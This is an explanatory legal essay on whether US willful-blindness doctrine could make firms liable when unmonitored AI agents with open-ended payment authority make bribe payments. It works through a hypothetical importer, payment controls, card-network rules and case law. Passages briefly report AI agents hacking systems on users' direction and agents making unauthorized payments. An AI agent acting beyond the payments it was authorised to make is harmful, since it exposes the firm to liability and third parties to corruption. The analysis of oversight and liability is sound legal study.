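# Willful blindness and firms that let AI agents make payments without monitoring them

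## AI agents that can pay, and the mental states the law asks about

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It can search, compare offers, fill in forms, write messages and, if given the means, pay. In 2026, payment companies began selling businesses cards made for AI agents to pay with. A firm that uses an AI agent in its own business is the agent's deployer. Some deployers approve every payment. Others grant open-ended payment authority, which lets the agent pay without approval of each payment and without tight limits on amount, payee or purpose. Monitoring means recording what the agent pays for and having a person or a system examine the records and act on them. Some deployers that grant open-ended payment authority do no monitoring.

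Suppose a payment made by an AI agent turns out to be a bribe. The firm did not order it and says, perhaps truthfully, that nobody there knew about it. In the United States, that defense does not always succeed. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was highly probable and took deliberate action to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011. Whether the doctrine applies to a firm that never looked at its agent's payments depends partly on what the firm could have seen and what monitoring it left switched off, and partly on what the law means by knowing.

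### From a credential to a payment

The simplest way to let an AI agent pay is to give it a company card. *Agent cards*, a help page from the financial-technology company Mercury, describes the steps. A person creates a virtual card in Mercury's app, ticks a box marked "Agent" and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent then requests the card number, expiry date and security code through a programming interface and enters them at a checkout, with no person taking part. It cannot raise its own limit or unfreeze its card. Mercury suggests uses such as vendor and procurement payments. In *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a report from the trade publication PYMNTS, Mercury's chief executive says that customers were already giving their agents ordinary virtual cards by hand before the company introduced agent cards.

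In the consumer version of card tokens that Visa documents for developers, a substitute number replaces the real card number. The agent's provider registers with Visa, the consumer approves a purchase instruction, and the agent retrieves a payment credential for that instruction.

A firm can also give an AI agent its bank credentials, but it then bears most of the risk. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on commercial payment orders, generally binds the customer to an order if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. This applies even to an order that nobody authorized, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin.

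The last way an agent can pay is through a digital wallet. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A website answers the agent's request with a demand for payment, the agent signs a transfer of stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency), and the transfer settles immediately. Nobody has a right to reverse it, whereas a cardholder can reverse a card payment through a chargeback.

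An agent that has a payment credential can make payments once it is given a goal. Earp-Thomas (2026), in *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, distinguishes tools that ask the user to approve each payment, tools that buy when a preset condition is met, and agents that receive goals and carry out whatever transactions serve them, with no human decision at the time of payment. He writes about shoppers, but companies also let agents spend company money. An October 2026 article on the legal-news site Mondaq advises general counsel whose agents pay invoices or move treasury funds. In the consumer wallet that the payments company Stripe describes in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person still reviews each spending request, though Stripe plans to let people choose when an agent may act without further approval.

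### The importer

In a hypothetical case, an importer's AI agent makes 4,000 payments a month, 200 of them to customs intermediaries, the brokers and handlers who deal with the customs office for the firm. The firm has told the agent to clear goods within 48 hours, but has given it no list of approved payees and no spending cap. The agent's payments are logged, but nobody reads the log. In four of the 200 payments each month, the intermediary passes money on to an official as a bribe.

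The bribes are one in a thousand of all payments, but one in fifty of the payments to intermediaries. A reviewer who checked 50 random payments each month would have about a 5% chance of drawing at least one bribe if the sample came from all 4,000 payments, and about a 69% chance if it came from the 200 payments to intermediaries. The reviewer might still not recognize the bribe, because it would look like any other payment to a broker. Whether the reviewer could tell the difference depends on which controls the importer had set.

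| Control | What it does | What it would reveal about the four bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Blocks payments above an amount, or above a total for the day or month | Little. A bribe the size of an ordinary fee passes under the cap |
| Approved-payee list | Limits the agent to named payees | An attempt to pay an unfamiliar intermediary. A bribe through a listed broker passes |
| Approval threshold | Sends some payments to a person first | The payee and the invoice, before the money leaves, if the payment meets the threshold |
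| Purpose field | Attaches a reason or a shipment number to each payment | A payment that matches no official charge, or whose stated reason is vague |
| Log | Keeps amount, payee and date | Repetition, such as round sums to one broker at one port, if someone reads it |
| Alert | Sends a message when a payment breaks a pattern | Unusual amounts, timing or payees, but not a bribe that has become routine |
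| Review | Has a person or a system examine the records and ask questions | What the broker did with the money, if the questions go that far |

A cap limits what a firm can lose but has little to do with what the money bought. The log that Mercury describes holds transaction details such as amount, merchant and date, so the importer could see that it paid a broker but not why. A purpose field would provide some of that information, but if the agent copies "handling fee" from the broker's invoice, the field will contain the broker's cover story.

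Firms can already buy most of these controls. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* documents limits per payment and per period, restrictions by type of merchant, labels that tie a payment to an order, and a request sent to the firm to approve or decline each charge before it goes through. The firm has two seconds by default to answer before the card's standing rules take over, so in practice software has to answer. The guide also suggests having an AI agent scan past transactions for unfamiliar businesses and freeze the card when it finds one. It says deployers may loosen the spending limits or "remove them for trusted agents with broad mandates". Ramp, which sells expense software, recommends sending first-time vendor payments to a human. That is the one standard rule that would have brought a newly hired customs broker to the attention of someone at the importer.

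The importer would not need to read all 4,000 payments a month. At five minutes each, the 200 intermediary payments would take one person about 17 hours a month. PYMNTS points out that agents will produce more transactions than firms designed manual review to handle. But the same report carries figures from Ramp, drawn from 50,000 businesses, in which companies that used AI agents to manage expenses saw out-of-policy spending events fall by 62% over two years. Those are a vendor's own numbers, and they concern company spending policy, with which a bribe inside a broker's invoice may comply. They still make it hard to argue that volume alone rules out monitoring.

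### What the card networks now require

Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). As Goodwin summarizes the rules, a company that lets users pay through agents must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user has delegated, and preserve records. The October 24 edition goes further by making the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions as if the cardholder had made the payment, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, a vendor of dispute software. Chargeflow also says that the agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set and that an order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.

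When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in spring 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents; the company works through separate programs. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced one of them in March. It creates a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Fourez expects organizations to need such a record too when an agent manages procurement or makes a cross-border payment for them. American Express followed on October 13 with a framework that records constraints, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, before the agent buys anything. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reported that the framework had no live integrations at that point.

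The card networks' checks are meant to prove that the customer authorized the purchase, which is not the issue in the importer's case. A bribe hidden in an ordinary fee to an ordinary broker can pass all of them. The rules do create records, so a firm whose agent pays through such a program will find it harder to say that no record existed. But the card rules don't cover an importer that pays its brokers by bank transfer or from a wallet.

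### One bribe, four states of mind

Criminal law grades wrongdoing partly by the defendant's mental state. The usual American classification comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for legislatures. It has four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

In one of the four bribes, the agent pays a customs broker $1,400 against an invoice for "expedited handling". The broker keeps $400 and gives $1,000 to an inspector, who releases the container. We can hold this payment fixed and vary only the mental state of the logistics manager who set up the agent.

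She acts with purpose if she wants the inspector to get the money and sets up the agent to make that happen. She acts with knowledge if the broker has told her where the $1,000 goes and she leaves the agent running, even if she dislikes the arrangement, because knowledge doesn't require desire. Recklessness means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead. She is reckless if she has heard that brokers at this port often pay inspectors, thinks hers might, and lets the payments continue because checking would slow the goods down. Negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. She is negligent if she never thinks of a bribe, although a careful manager would have asked what "expedited handling" was.

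*Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for AI on the law and policy site Just Security, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require a defendant to know the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not to know that it was unlawful. Some statutes also require willfulness, which includes knowing that the conduct is illegal.

If nobody at the importer wanted a bribe, purpose is ruled out, and the dispute is over whether the manager knew, was reckless or was careless. The outward facts are the same in each case, with one instruction, one payment and one unread log. If a statute requires knowledge, proof that she was reckless or careless is not enough to convict her. Other statutes punish recklessness, and some civil rules impose liability for carelessness alone. So a great deal of money, and sometimes a prison sentence, can depend on whether she knew about the bribe, suspected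 it or never thought about it. Willful blindness lets a court treat someone who lacks actual knowledge as if she had it, and the hard part is keeping it from covering everyone who was merely reckless.

Even recklessness can be hard to prove against a company. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. The guide pairs this case with *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbor after roughly 30 incidents and repeated warnings. The state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering another's life was enough for implied malice, the mental element of second-degree murder. Knoller had been warned about her own two dogs, but a manager who has read that customs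 corruption is common has not thereby been warned about her own broker.

### The agent as instrument, and the decided cases

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so the law treats it as the firm's instrument and looks for the mental state in people, here the manager. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird on AI agents that break into computer systems, says that when a user directs an agent to hack, the guilty mind is the user's and courts are likely to see the agent as a tool. In a civil case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity. California has since enacted a statute that generally stops civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

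Treating the agent as an instrument removes one excuse but creates a problem for prosecutors. When a human employee knowingly pays a bribe for the company's benefit, American law can hold the company responsible for the employee's crime, a principle that goes back to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, *New York Central*. If software replaces that employee, the payment still happens, but the person who knew about the bribe is no longer there. Just Security expects companies' vicarious criminal liability for their AI's actions to become more likely. But if a crime requires knowledge, prosecutors must still show that someone knew. At the importer, that could be someone who set up the agent, supervised it or left it alone.

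Neither of these two legal surveys includes a ruling on willful blindness in deploying an AI agent. On July 30, 2026, Alston & Bird reported no cases on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute. That report concerns hacking, so it does not show whether any court has considered an agent's payments.

The closest cases address other questions. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil suit over an AI browser that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, the court granted a preliminary injunction, largely because the access allegedly continued after Amazon had expressly revoked permission. An appeal is pending, and the injunction is on hold. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. *California v.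 OpenAI*, filed on November 16, 2026, is closer to the subject of monitoring. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the complaint accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case concerns cyberattacks rather than payments, and it is too new to have produced a ruling.

The most direct comment on the question so far is a forecast by the law firm Alston & Bird. It suggests that a court may distinguish between an organization that deploys capable agents but deliberately avoids finding out how they reach their goals and one whose agent did something genuinely unexpected. The firm lists four factors that could affect the court's judgment: ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, no response to repeated signs of unauthorized behavior, and permissions that the operator knew were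 excessive.

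## The willful blindness test in Global-Tech v. SEB

Global-Tech v. SEB, the leading American case on willful blindness, concerns a patented deep fryer. In the late 1980s SEB, a French maker of home appliances, designed a fryer that stayed cool on the outside because a layer of air separated the metal pot from a plastic housing. SEB obtained a US patent in 1991, and the fryer sold well. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. The fryer it bought had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

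Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and wrote in August 1997 that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that month. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the suit in April. Pentalpha then sold the fryer to two more companies anyway. Justice Samuel Alito gives this account in the Supreme Court's opinion of May 31, 2011, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. SEB settled with Sunbeam for $2 million and then sued Pentalpha. A jury found for SEB and set a royalty of $4.65 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011).

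A company can infringe a patent directly without knowing that the patent exists. But SEB also claimed that Pentalpha had induced Sunbeam and the others to infringe, and Pentalpha replied that it could not have induced infringement of a patent it had never heard of. No direct evidence showed that it knew of the patent before April 1998. The statute makes liable anyone who "actively induces infringement" and does not mention knowledge. Alito compared this to saying that a salesman induced a customer to buy a damaged car, which could be true whether or not the salesman knew about the damage. Relying on a 1964 precedent about a neighboring provision, all nine justices agreed that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. Eight of them held that willful blindness satisfies this requirement.

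### The two requirements

Alito drew the test from the federal appeals courts, which had used the doctrine in criminal cases for decades. To be willfully blind, a defendant "must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". "Subjectively" means that the defendant must actually hold the belief, so it is not enough that a sensible person in the same position would have held it.

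He set this standard above recklessness and negligence, which he defined as the Model Penal Code does. A willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts", while a reckless one "merely knows" of a risk. He adapted the first phrase from Glanville Williams, a scholar of English criminal law.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had upheld the verdict against Pentalpha on a looser standard. It asked whether Pentalpha had shown "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that SEB had a patent, and it treated such indifference as a form of actual knowledge. Alito faulted this standard for allowing a finding of knowledge when the defendant knew only of a risk, rather than believing that something was highly probable. He also objected that it required no active effort to avoid knowing, because a person can be indifferent without doing anything.

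The correction matters if the importer's logistics manager suspects that her broker may be bribing inspectors and lets the AI agent keep paying. Under the Federal Circuit's standard, a court could have found that she knew of the bribes because she was aware of the risk and chose to disregard it. Under the Supreme Court's test, she is reckless unless the evidence also shows that she believed bribery was highly probable and took steps to avoid finding out.

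### The evidence against Pentalpha

Alito did not sort the evidence under the two requirements, but most of it divides fairly easily. On belief, Pentalpha's president, John Sham, testified that the company did market research and gathered as much information as it could. Pentalpha therefore knew that SEB's fryer was an innovation in the American market and that sales were growing. It also copied all the working parts, which showed that it thought the technology was valuable. A company that thinks a successful new product is worth copying in full has good reason to expect a patent on it.

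Alito saw revealing evidence of avoidance in Pentalpha's decision to copy an overseas model while designing for the American market. Sham, a named inventor on numerous US patents, knew that products made for other markets usually lack US patent markings. Taken alone, the decision is fairly weak evidence, because a Hong Kong company might buy a fryer in Hong Kong simply because it is based there.

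Sham's silence toward the lawyer is much harder to explain innocently. The name of the company whose product the client copied is among the most useful facts for a patent search, and Sham could easily have shared it. Alito could think of no motive for withholding it except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Asked at trial whether the information would have helped the lawyer do better, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job" and that he hired attorneys to do it. The silence also supports both requirements, since a person who thinks there is no patent has little reason to hide the source of a design from the lawyer looking for one.

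Pentalpha had started an inquiry and then undermined it. The opinion leaves unclear whether a firm that never starts one can also be said to have taken a deliberate action.

The justices were also reviewing a verdict, so they viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to SEB and asked only whether a jury could have found willful blindness. The trial judge had not instructed the jury on the new test. Pentalpha asked for the chance to seek a new trial on that ground, but the Court refused because the company had not challenged the instructions on appeal, so no jury ever applied the test to the facts of the case.

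### From English law to Jewell

The doctrine emerged in English law around 1860, about 150 years before the 2011 decision in *Global-Tech*. The classic illustration is an innkeeper who stays out of his back room to avoid seeing the gambling he believes is happening there. In 1882 an American trial judge told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think a person may close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead ignorance. The Supreme Court came close to the idea in *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which involved a bank officer who certified checks that the customer didn't have enough money to cover. The Court wrote that the officer acted willfully if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the funds. In 1962 the Model Penal Code included a version of the doctrine in its definition of knowledge. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware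 of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

Later courts and scholars cite the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976) more than any other decision on willful blindness. In a bar in Tijuana, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because the offer "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. According to a federal agent, Jewell later said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate further. A secret compartment behind the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana.

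The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeals judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that if a conviction required positive knowledge, deliberate ignorance would become a defense, and drug traffickers would take full advantage of it.

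Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, wrote the dissent in *Jewell*. He imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. Even if the child firmly intends to take it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The jury instruction in *Jewell* did not mention high probability, which the *Global-Tech* test now requires. Kennedy also objected that the judge had not told the jury to acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs in the car. Alito's two requirements do not include that exception, but some courts state it separately. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for criminal juries, includes it and also protects a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

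### The equal-culpability argument

The majority in *Jewell* gave two reasons for treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and Alito repeated both. One concerns the meaning of the word. People ordinarily say that they know things of which they are less than certain, so someone who knows enough to avoid the proof already knows, in effect. The other reason is moral, and Alito called it the traditional rationale. Courts seldom set it out in full, but it needs roughly these steps:

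1. When a statute punishes only those who act knowingly, it does so because acting with knowledge is especially blameworthy.
2. A person who believes that a fact is highly probable, deliberately avoids confirming it and then acts is as blameworthy as a person who knows the fact.
3. The law should treat equally blameworthy people alike.
4. A court may therefore count willful blindness as the knowledge that the statute requires.

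Much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like one in Sarch's *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019). The chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to mention the subject to him again and to stay away from any engineer who might know about it. If his ignorance were a defense, other executives would have a reason to give the same orders. As Sarch points out, the law would reward people for committing crimes in ignorance.

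Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* 35 years earlier, before joining the Supreme Court, was the sole dissenter in *Global-Tech* in 2011. He agreed that inducement requires knowledge but denied that willful blindness is knowledge. He doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and argued that even if it is, judges had no authority to substitute it for knowledge.

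### Whether blindness is knowledge

Kennedy wrote that a person can believe there is a high probability that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. Such a person cannot be said to know that it does. *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, a 1994 article by Husak and Callender that Kennedy cited, gives a clearer example. Smith and Jones each find a gem and correctly believe, on the same thin evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he skips the test because he doesn't want to know. Jones may deserve blame for that, but he has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith does not know that his gem is a diamond, neither does Jones.

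This seems right, but it applies to fewer defendants than it might appear to. Husak and Callender accept that many willfully ignorant defendants do know the truth in the ordinary sense, because the facts that make them afraid to look are good evidence of it. A courier can know what is in a suitcase without opening it. Kennedy thought so too. He noted that juries may infer knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid proof, and that a jury might even find that Pentalpha actually knew, so he saw no need for a separate doctrine.

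The *Jewell* majority had already answered that point. They wrote that many couriers can truthfully testify that they have no positive knowledge of what they carry. If the law demanded positive knowledge, a jury could convict those couriers only by misjudging their honesty or disregarding the law. So the two sides would convict many of the same people, but they disagree about the defendant who strongly suspected the truth, avoided the proof and honestly did not know.

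### Whether blindness is as blameworthy

Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who knowingly puts a lying client on the stand is no worse than one who avoids learning that the client is lying. He thought the answer was not obvious and might depend on the lawyer's reasons for staying ignorant. Husak and Callender complain that courts often assert that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge but seldom defend the claim. They add that the typical willfully ignorant defendant is a drug courier, who plays a smaller part than the people who organize the trade and may therefore deserve less blame.

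The point about couriers shows that a courier may be less guilty than an organizer, but not that a willfully ignorant courier is less guilty than one who knows. Sarch's statement of the thesis uses the right comparison, between two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The thesis holds if the willfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows.

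Even in this form, the thesis that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge does not always hold. Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, gives the example of Patty, who helps her son with a crate and chooses not to find out whether it contains anything illegal because she wants to preserve their relationship. She meets the usual definition of willful ignorance, but she seems less guilty than a mother who knows what is in the crate. Sarch concludes that the version of the thesis many courts use is too broad. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes Sarch's narrower version: a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if she is sufficiently culpable for breaching a duty to inform herself reasonably. The *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that this duty arises only when a person suspects that the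 fact is true.

Courts have not adopted this restriction, though it fits the importer well. A manager who suspects her brokers of bribery could have someone read the payments to intermediaries each month, and that would be hard to call unreasonable. Under Sarch's account, she would have no such duty if she suspected nothing, however careless she was.

Kennedy also objected that the moral argument suits criminal law, which punishes people because they deserve it. The Constitution gives patent law the practical purpose of promoting progress, he wrote, so equal blame is irrelevant. The majority replied in a footnote that it could not see why progress requires protecting people who encourage others to violate patent rights and take deliberate steps to remain ignorant of those rights.

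### Whether judges may widen a statute

Kennedy maintained that even if willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, judges should not extend a statute by analogy, because the legislature decides which states of mind to punish. Husak and Callender support him with a comparison to murder. Many people think that an assassin who misses is as guilty as one who hits, but nobody concludes that a court may convict the one who misses of murder, because murder requires a death. Likewise, a state of mind as blameworthy as knowledge is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy could therefore grant the first three steps of the argument above and still reject the fourth, since it is the legislature's job to treat equally blameworthy people alike.

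Alito relied on the doctrine's long history and on its acceptance by every federal appeals court, with the possible exception of the D.C. Circuit, rather than addressing this objection in general terms. Kennedy replied that the Court does not usually decide important questions by counting appeals courts. He also read *Spurr* more narrowly, as a case about inferring a wrongful intent from the circumstances.

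The judges in *Jewell* gave a better answer by arguing that the issue was what Congress meant by "knowingly". Courts had long applied the word to people who deliberately avoid the truth, and Congress presumably adopts the settled meaning of a legal term when it uses one. If so, the judges were interpreting the statute and did not need an analogy. This argument works best for statutes that Congress passed after the meaning had settled, and it requires a court to interpret the statute. Charlow (1992), in *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability*, found that courts usually read willful ignorance into knowledge statutes without trying to justify it as interpretation. Simons (2022) still described the assumption that legislatures intended this reading as largely unexamined. Sarch thinks legislatures could solve the problem by writing the doctrine into their statutes.

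The objection is weaker in *Global-Tech* than in most criminal cases, because the inducement provision does not contain the word "knowing" and the justices had inferred the knowledge requirement themselves. A defendant charged under a criminal statute that contains the word can point to language Congress chose.

### How far the test reaches

The Court decided only that the doctrine applies in civil suits for inducing patent infringement. But it took the test from criminal cases and presented it as what the appeals courts already required. Kennedy thought the Court appeared to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, and complained that it had done so without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service read the opinion much the same way, and noted that the Supreme Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for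 knowledge.

Lawyers disagreed about whom the decision would help. Walsh (2011), in *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door to More Wrongful Criminal Convictions*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned of serious damage to federal criminal law. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, saw much-needed limits in the Court's framing of the doctrine. The second view is better supported, because nearly every appeals court was already using willful blindness against criminal defendants. Defendants therefore lost little when the Supreme Court approved the doctrine, and they gained a test that requires deliberate action.

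How much they gained depends on whether lower courts take the formula literally. Alito wrote that the appeals courts "all appear to agree" on the two requirements. The official summary that FindLaw prints above the opinion omits "appear to". Simons objects that the Court glossed over significant differences, since neither the Model Penal Code nor *United States v. Heredia*, a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision, requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. His reading of *Heredia* is debatable, because the Ninth Circuit's model instruction draws on that case and does require deliberate avoidance. But he has a point about the appeals courts generally. Alito cited a Seventh Circuit decision as agreeing with him, but it refers to strong suspicion together with "active indifference to the truth", which sounds much like the deliberate indifference he rejected on the same page.

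Criminal courts have nonetheless used the test. Sarch reports that the Ninth Circuit cited *Global-Tech* in a 2013 criminal case, *United States v. Yi*, to support requiring only the two elements, without the proof of motive that some circuits also require.

The opinion is persuasive for other civil claims but does not settle whether the test applies to them. Alito relied on the doctrine's long use and wide acceptance, which are not specific to patents, so a court could apply the same reasoning to any federal civil statute that requires knowledge. Courts used the doctrine in civil matters both before and after Global-Tech. The decisions Sarch collects include a 1994 appeals ruling on the forfeiture of a Rolls-Royce and a 2013 Tax Court ruling that a man committed tax fraud because he was willfully blind in order to get and keep clients. The test is unnecessary for claims that require only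 carelessness, and state courts decide for themselves what knowledge means under state law. Congress can also write its own definition of knowledge, as it did for bribery in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA).

According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices left open, even for patents, whether a defendant must know of a specific patent or only that some patent very probably exists. A prosecutor would face the same question with the importer's manager, who may be almost sure that some of her brokers pay bribes but not suspect any particular payment.

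## What the firm must believe is highly probable

The importer's logistics manager could believe that AI agents sometimes misbehave, that her own agent is probably making some unlawful payments each month, or that one particular payment, the $1,400 for "expedited handling", is probably a bribe. *Global-Tech* leaves open which of these beliefs is enough and what percentage counts as a high probability.

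Believing that AI agents sometimes misbehave is not enough to meet this requirement. Almost every deployer believes that, and knowing of a risk makes a person reckless at most. Believing that the $1,400 payment is probably a bribe is clearly enough. That belief is as specific as the one in *Global-Tech*, where the question was whether Pentalpha believed that a patent very probably covered one fryer. The hard case is a firm that believes its agent is making some unlawful payments. A firm with thousands of unread payments is more likely to believe this than to suspect any particular payment.

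### A near-certain bribe among payments that are probably clean

If each of the importer's 200 monthly payments to customs intermediaries independently has a 2% chance of being a bribe, the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one bribe is about 98%. A manager who accepts these figures is about 98% sure that at least one of the month's payments is a bribe, but also 98% sure that any given payment is clean.

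Most of this certainty comes from the number of payments. If each payment has a 2% chance of being a bribe, at least one bribe is more likely than not after 35 payments. Even if only one payment in a thousand were a bribe, a year's 2,400 payments to intermediaries would have about a 91% chance of including one.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a corrupt broker probably bribes more than once. Suppose instead that ten brokers receive 20 payments each, that each broker has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, and that a corrupt broker bribes an inspector on one shipment in five. The chance that any single payment involves a bribe is still 2%, but the chance of at least one bribe in the month drops to about 65%. Clustering also means that once the manager learns of one bribe, the chance that any other payment to that broker involves a bribe rises from 2% to 20%. In a new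 month of 20 payments to that broker, she should be about 99% sure of at least one more bribe, although each payment is still probably clean.

### Whether belief about the whole group should count

Suppose the manager loads 200 crates onto a truck, knowing that exactly four contain cocaine but not which four. She knows she is shipping cocaine even though she can't identify the four crates, because she ships all 200. The importer likewise pays every invoice. If certainty about the whole load counts as knowledge, then a 98% belief about the month's payments seems to count as belief in a high probability.

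*Global-Tech* itself also provides some support. In the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), Alito discusses *Grokster*, a 2005 case about companies that distributed file-sharing software. He writes that the companies were "fully aware", in the ordinary sense of the term, that people routinely used the software to infringe copyrights, and he does not suggest that they needed to know about particular songs. But the companies had also promoted their software for infringement, so we can infer little from the remark about a firm that merely expects some wrongdoing.

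A better reason to count a firm's belief about its payments as a group is that a rule requiring suspicion of a particular payment would reward firms for making many payments and not checking them. The probability for each of the importer's payments stays at 2% only because nobody looks. If someone read the invoices and questioned the brokers, it would fall to nearly zero for most payments and rise well above 2% for a few.

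If belief about the group counted, every large business would meet the belief requirement on any ordinary day, and only the requirement of deliberate avoidance would protect it. A company with 50,000 employees, for example, can be almost certain that somebody padded an expense claim this month. Alito wanted a defendant who can almost be said to have known the critical facts. It is hard to say that about a manager when each payment has only a 2% chance of being a bribe.

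The Model Penal Code's exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist runs into the same difficulty. The exception would always protect the manager if it were applied to each payment separately, since she honestly believes that each one is clean, but it would not protect her if it were applied to the month's payments together. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, in which it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose while knowing that one of them will win.

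The objection about size is much weaker when the group is small and its members have something suspicious in common. Nearly every company has some improper spending, and knowing that reveals little about any part of it. A belief that some of the money paid to a particular broker goes to inspectors concerns a few payments that a person could check. The form of the charge may matter too. A charge covering only the $1,400 payment raises the question of what the manager believed about that payment, while a charge covering a year's dealings with one broker gives the prosecutor more room to rely on a belief about the series.

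### Tiffany, Taamneh and Cox

Courts have faced the same problem with online services, whose operators know that some users break the law but often don't know which. In the Second Circuit case *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010), Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit silver that sellers listed on its site. Tiffany had bought items through eBay and judged 73.1% of them to be counterfeit in 2004 and 75.5% in 2005. The trial judge found these surveys methodologically flawed. He concluded only that a significant portion of the silver was counterfeit and that eBay knew some portion might be. If Tiffany's figures had been sound, any given listing would probably have been fake, and knowing the overall rate would have been nearly as good as knowing which listings were counterfeit.

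Trademark law makes a company liable if it keeps supplying a service to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. A company can have reason to know without actually knowing, but the appeals court in Tiffany v. eBay still required "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing". eBay, which had removed the listings that Tiffany reported, usually within 24 hours, and had suspended repeat offenders, won the case.

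The court's next passage, on willful blindness, helps the other side. According to the copy published by WIPO, the court wrote that a provider with reason to suspect infringement "may not shield itself from learning of the particular infringing transactions". Under this approach, a defendant who has a general suspicion must not avoid learning the particulars. The court later took the same approach in *Omega v. 375 Canal*, a case about a landlord whose premises were used to sell counterfeit watches. According to the National Law Review, a defendant could not escape liability by not knowing of a specific infringer if it was willfully blind to the infringer's identity.

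These two decisions are the best authority for counting a belief about the payments as a group. But *Tiffany* came a year before *Global-Tech*, and "reason to suspect" is a weaker belief than the Supreme Court now requires. A court could follow *Tiffany* on how specific the belief must be and *Global-Tech* on how strong it must be. It would then ask whether the manager thought it highly probable that some of the payments were bribes, and whether she deliberately avoided learning which.

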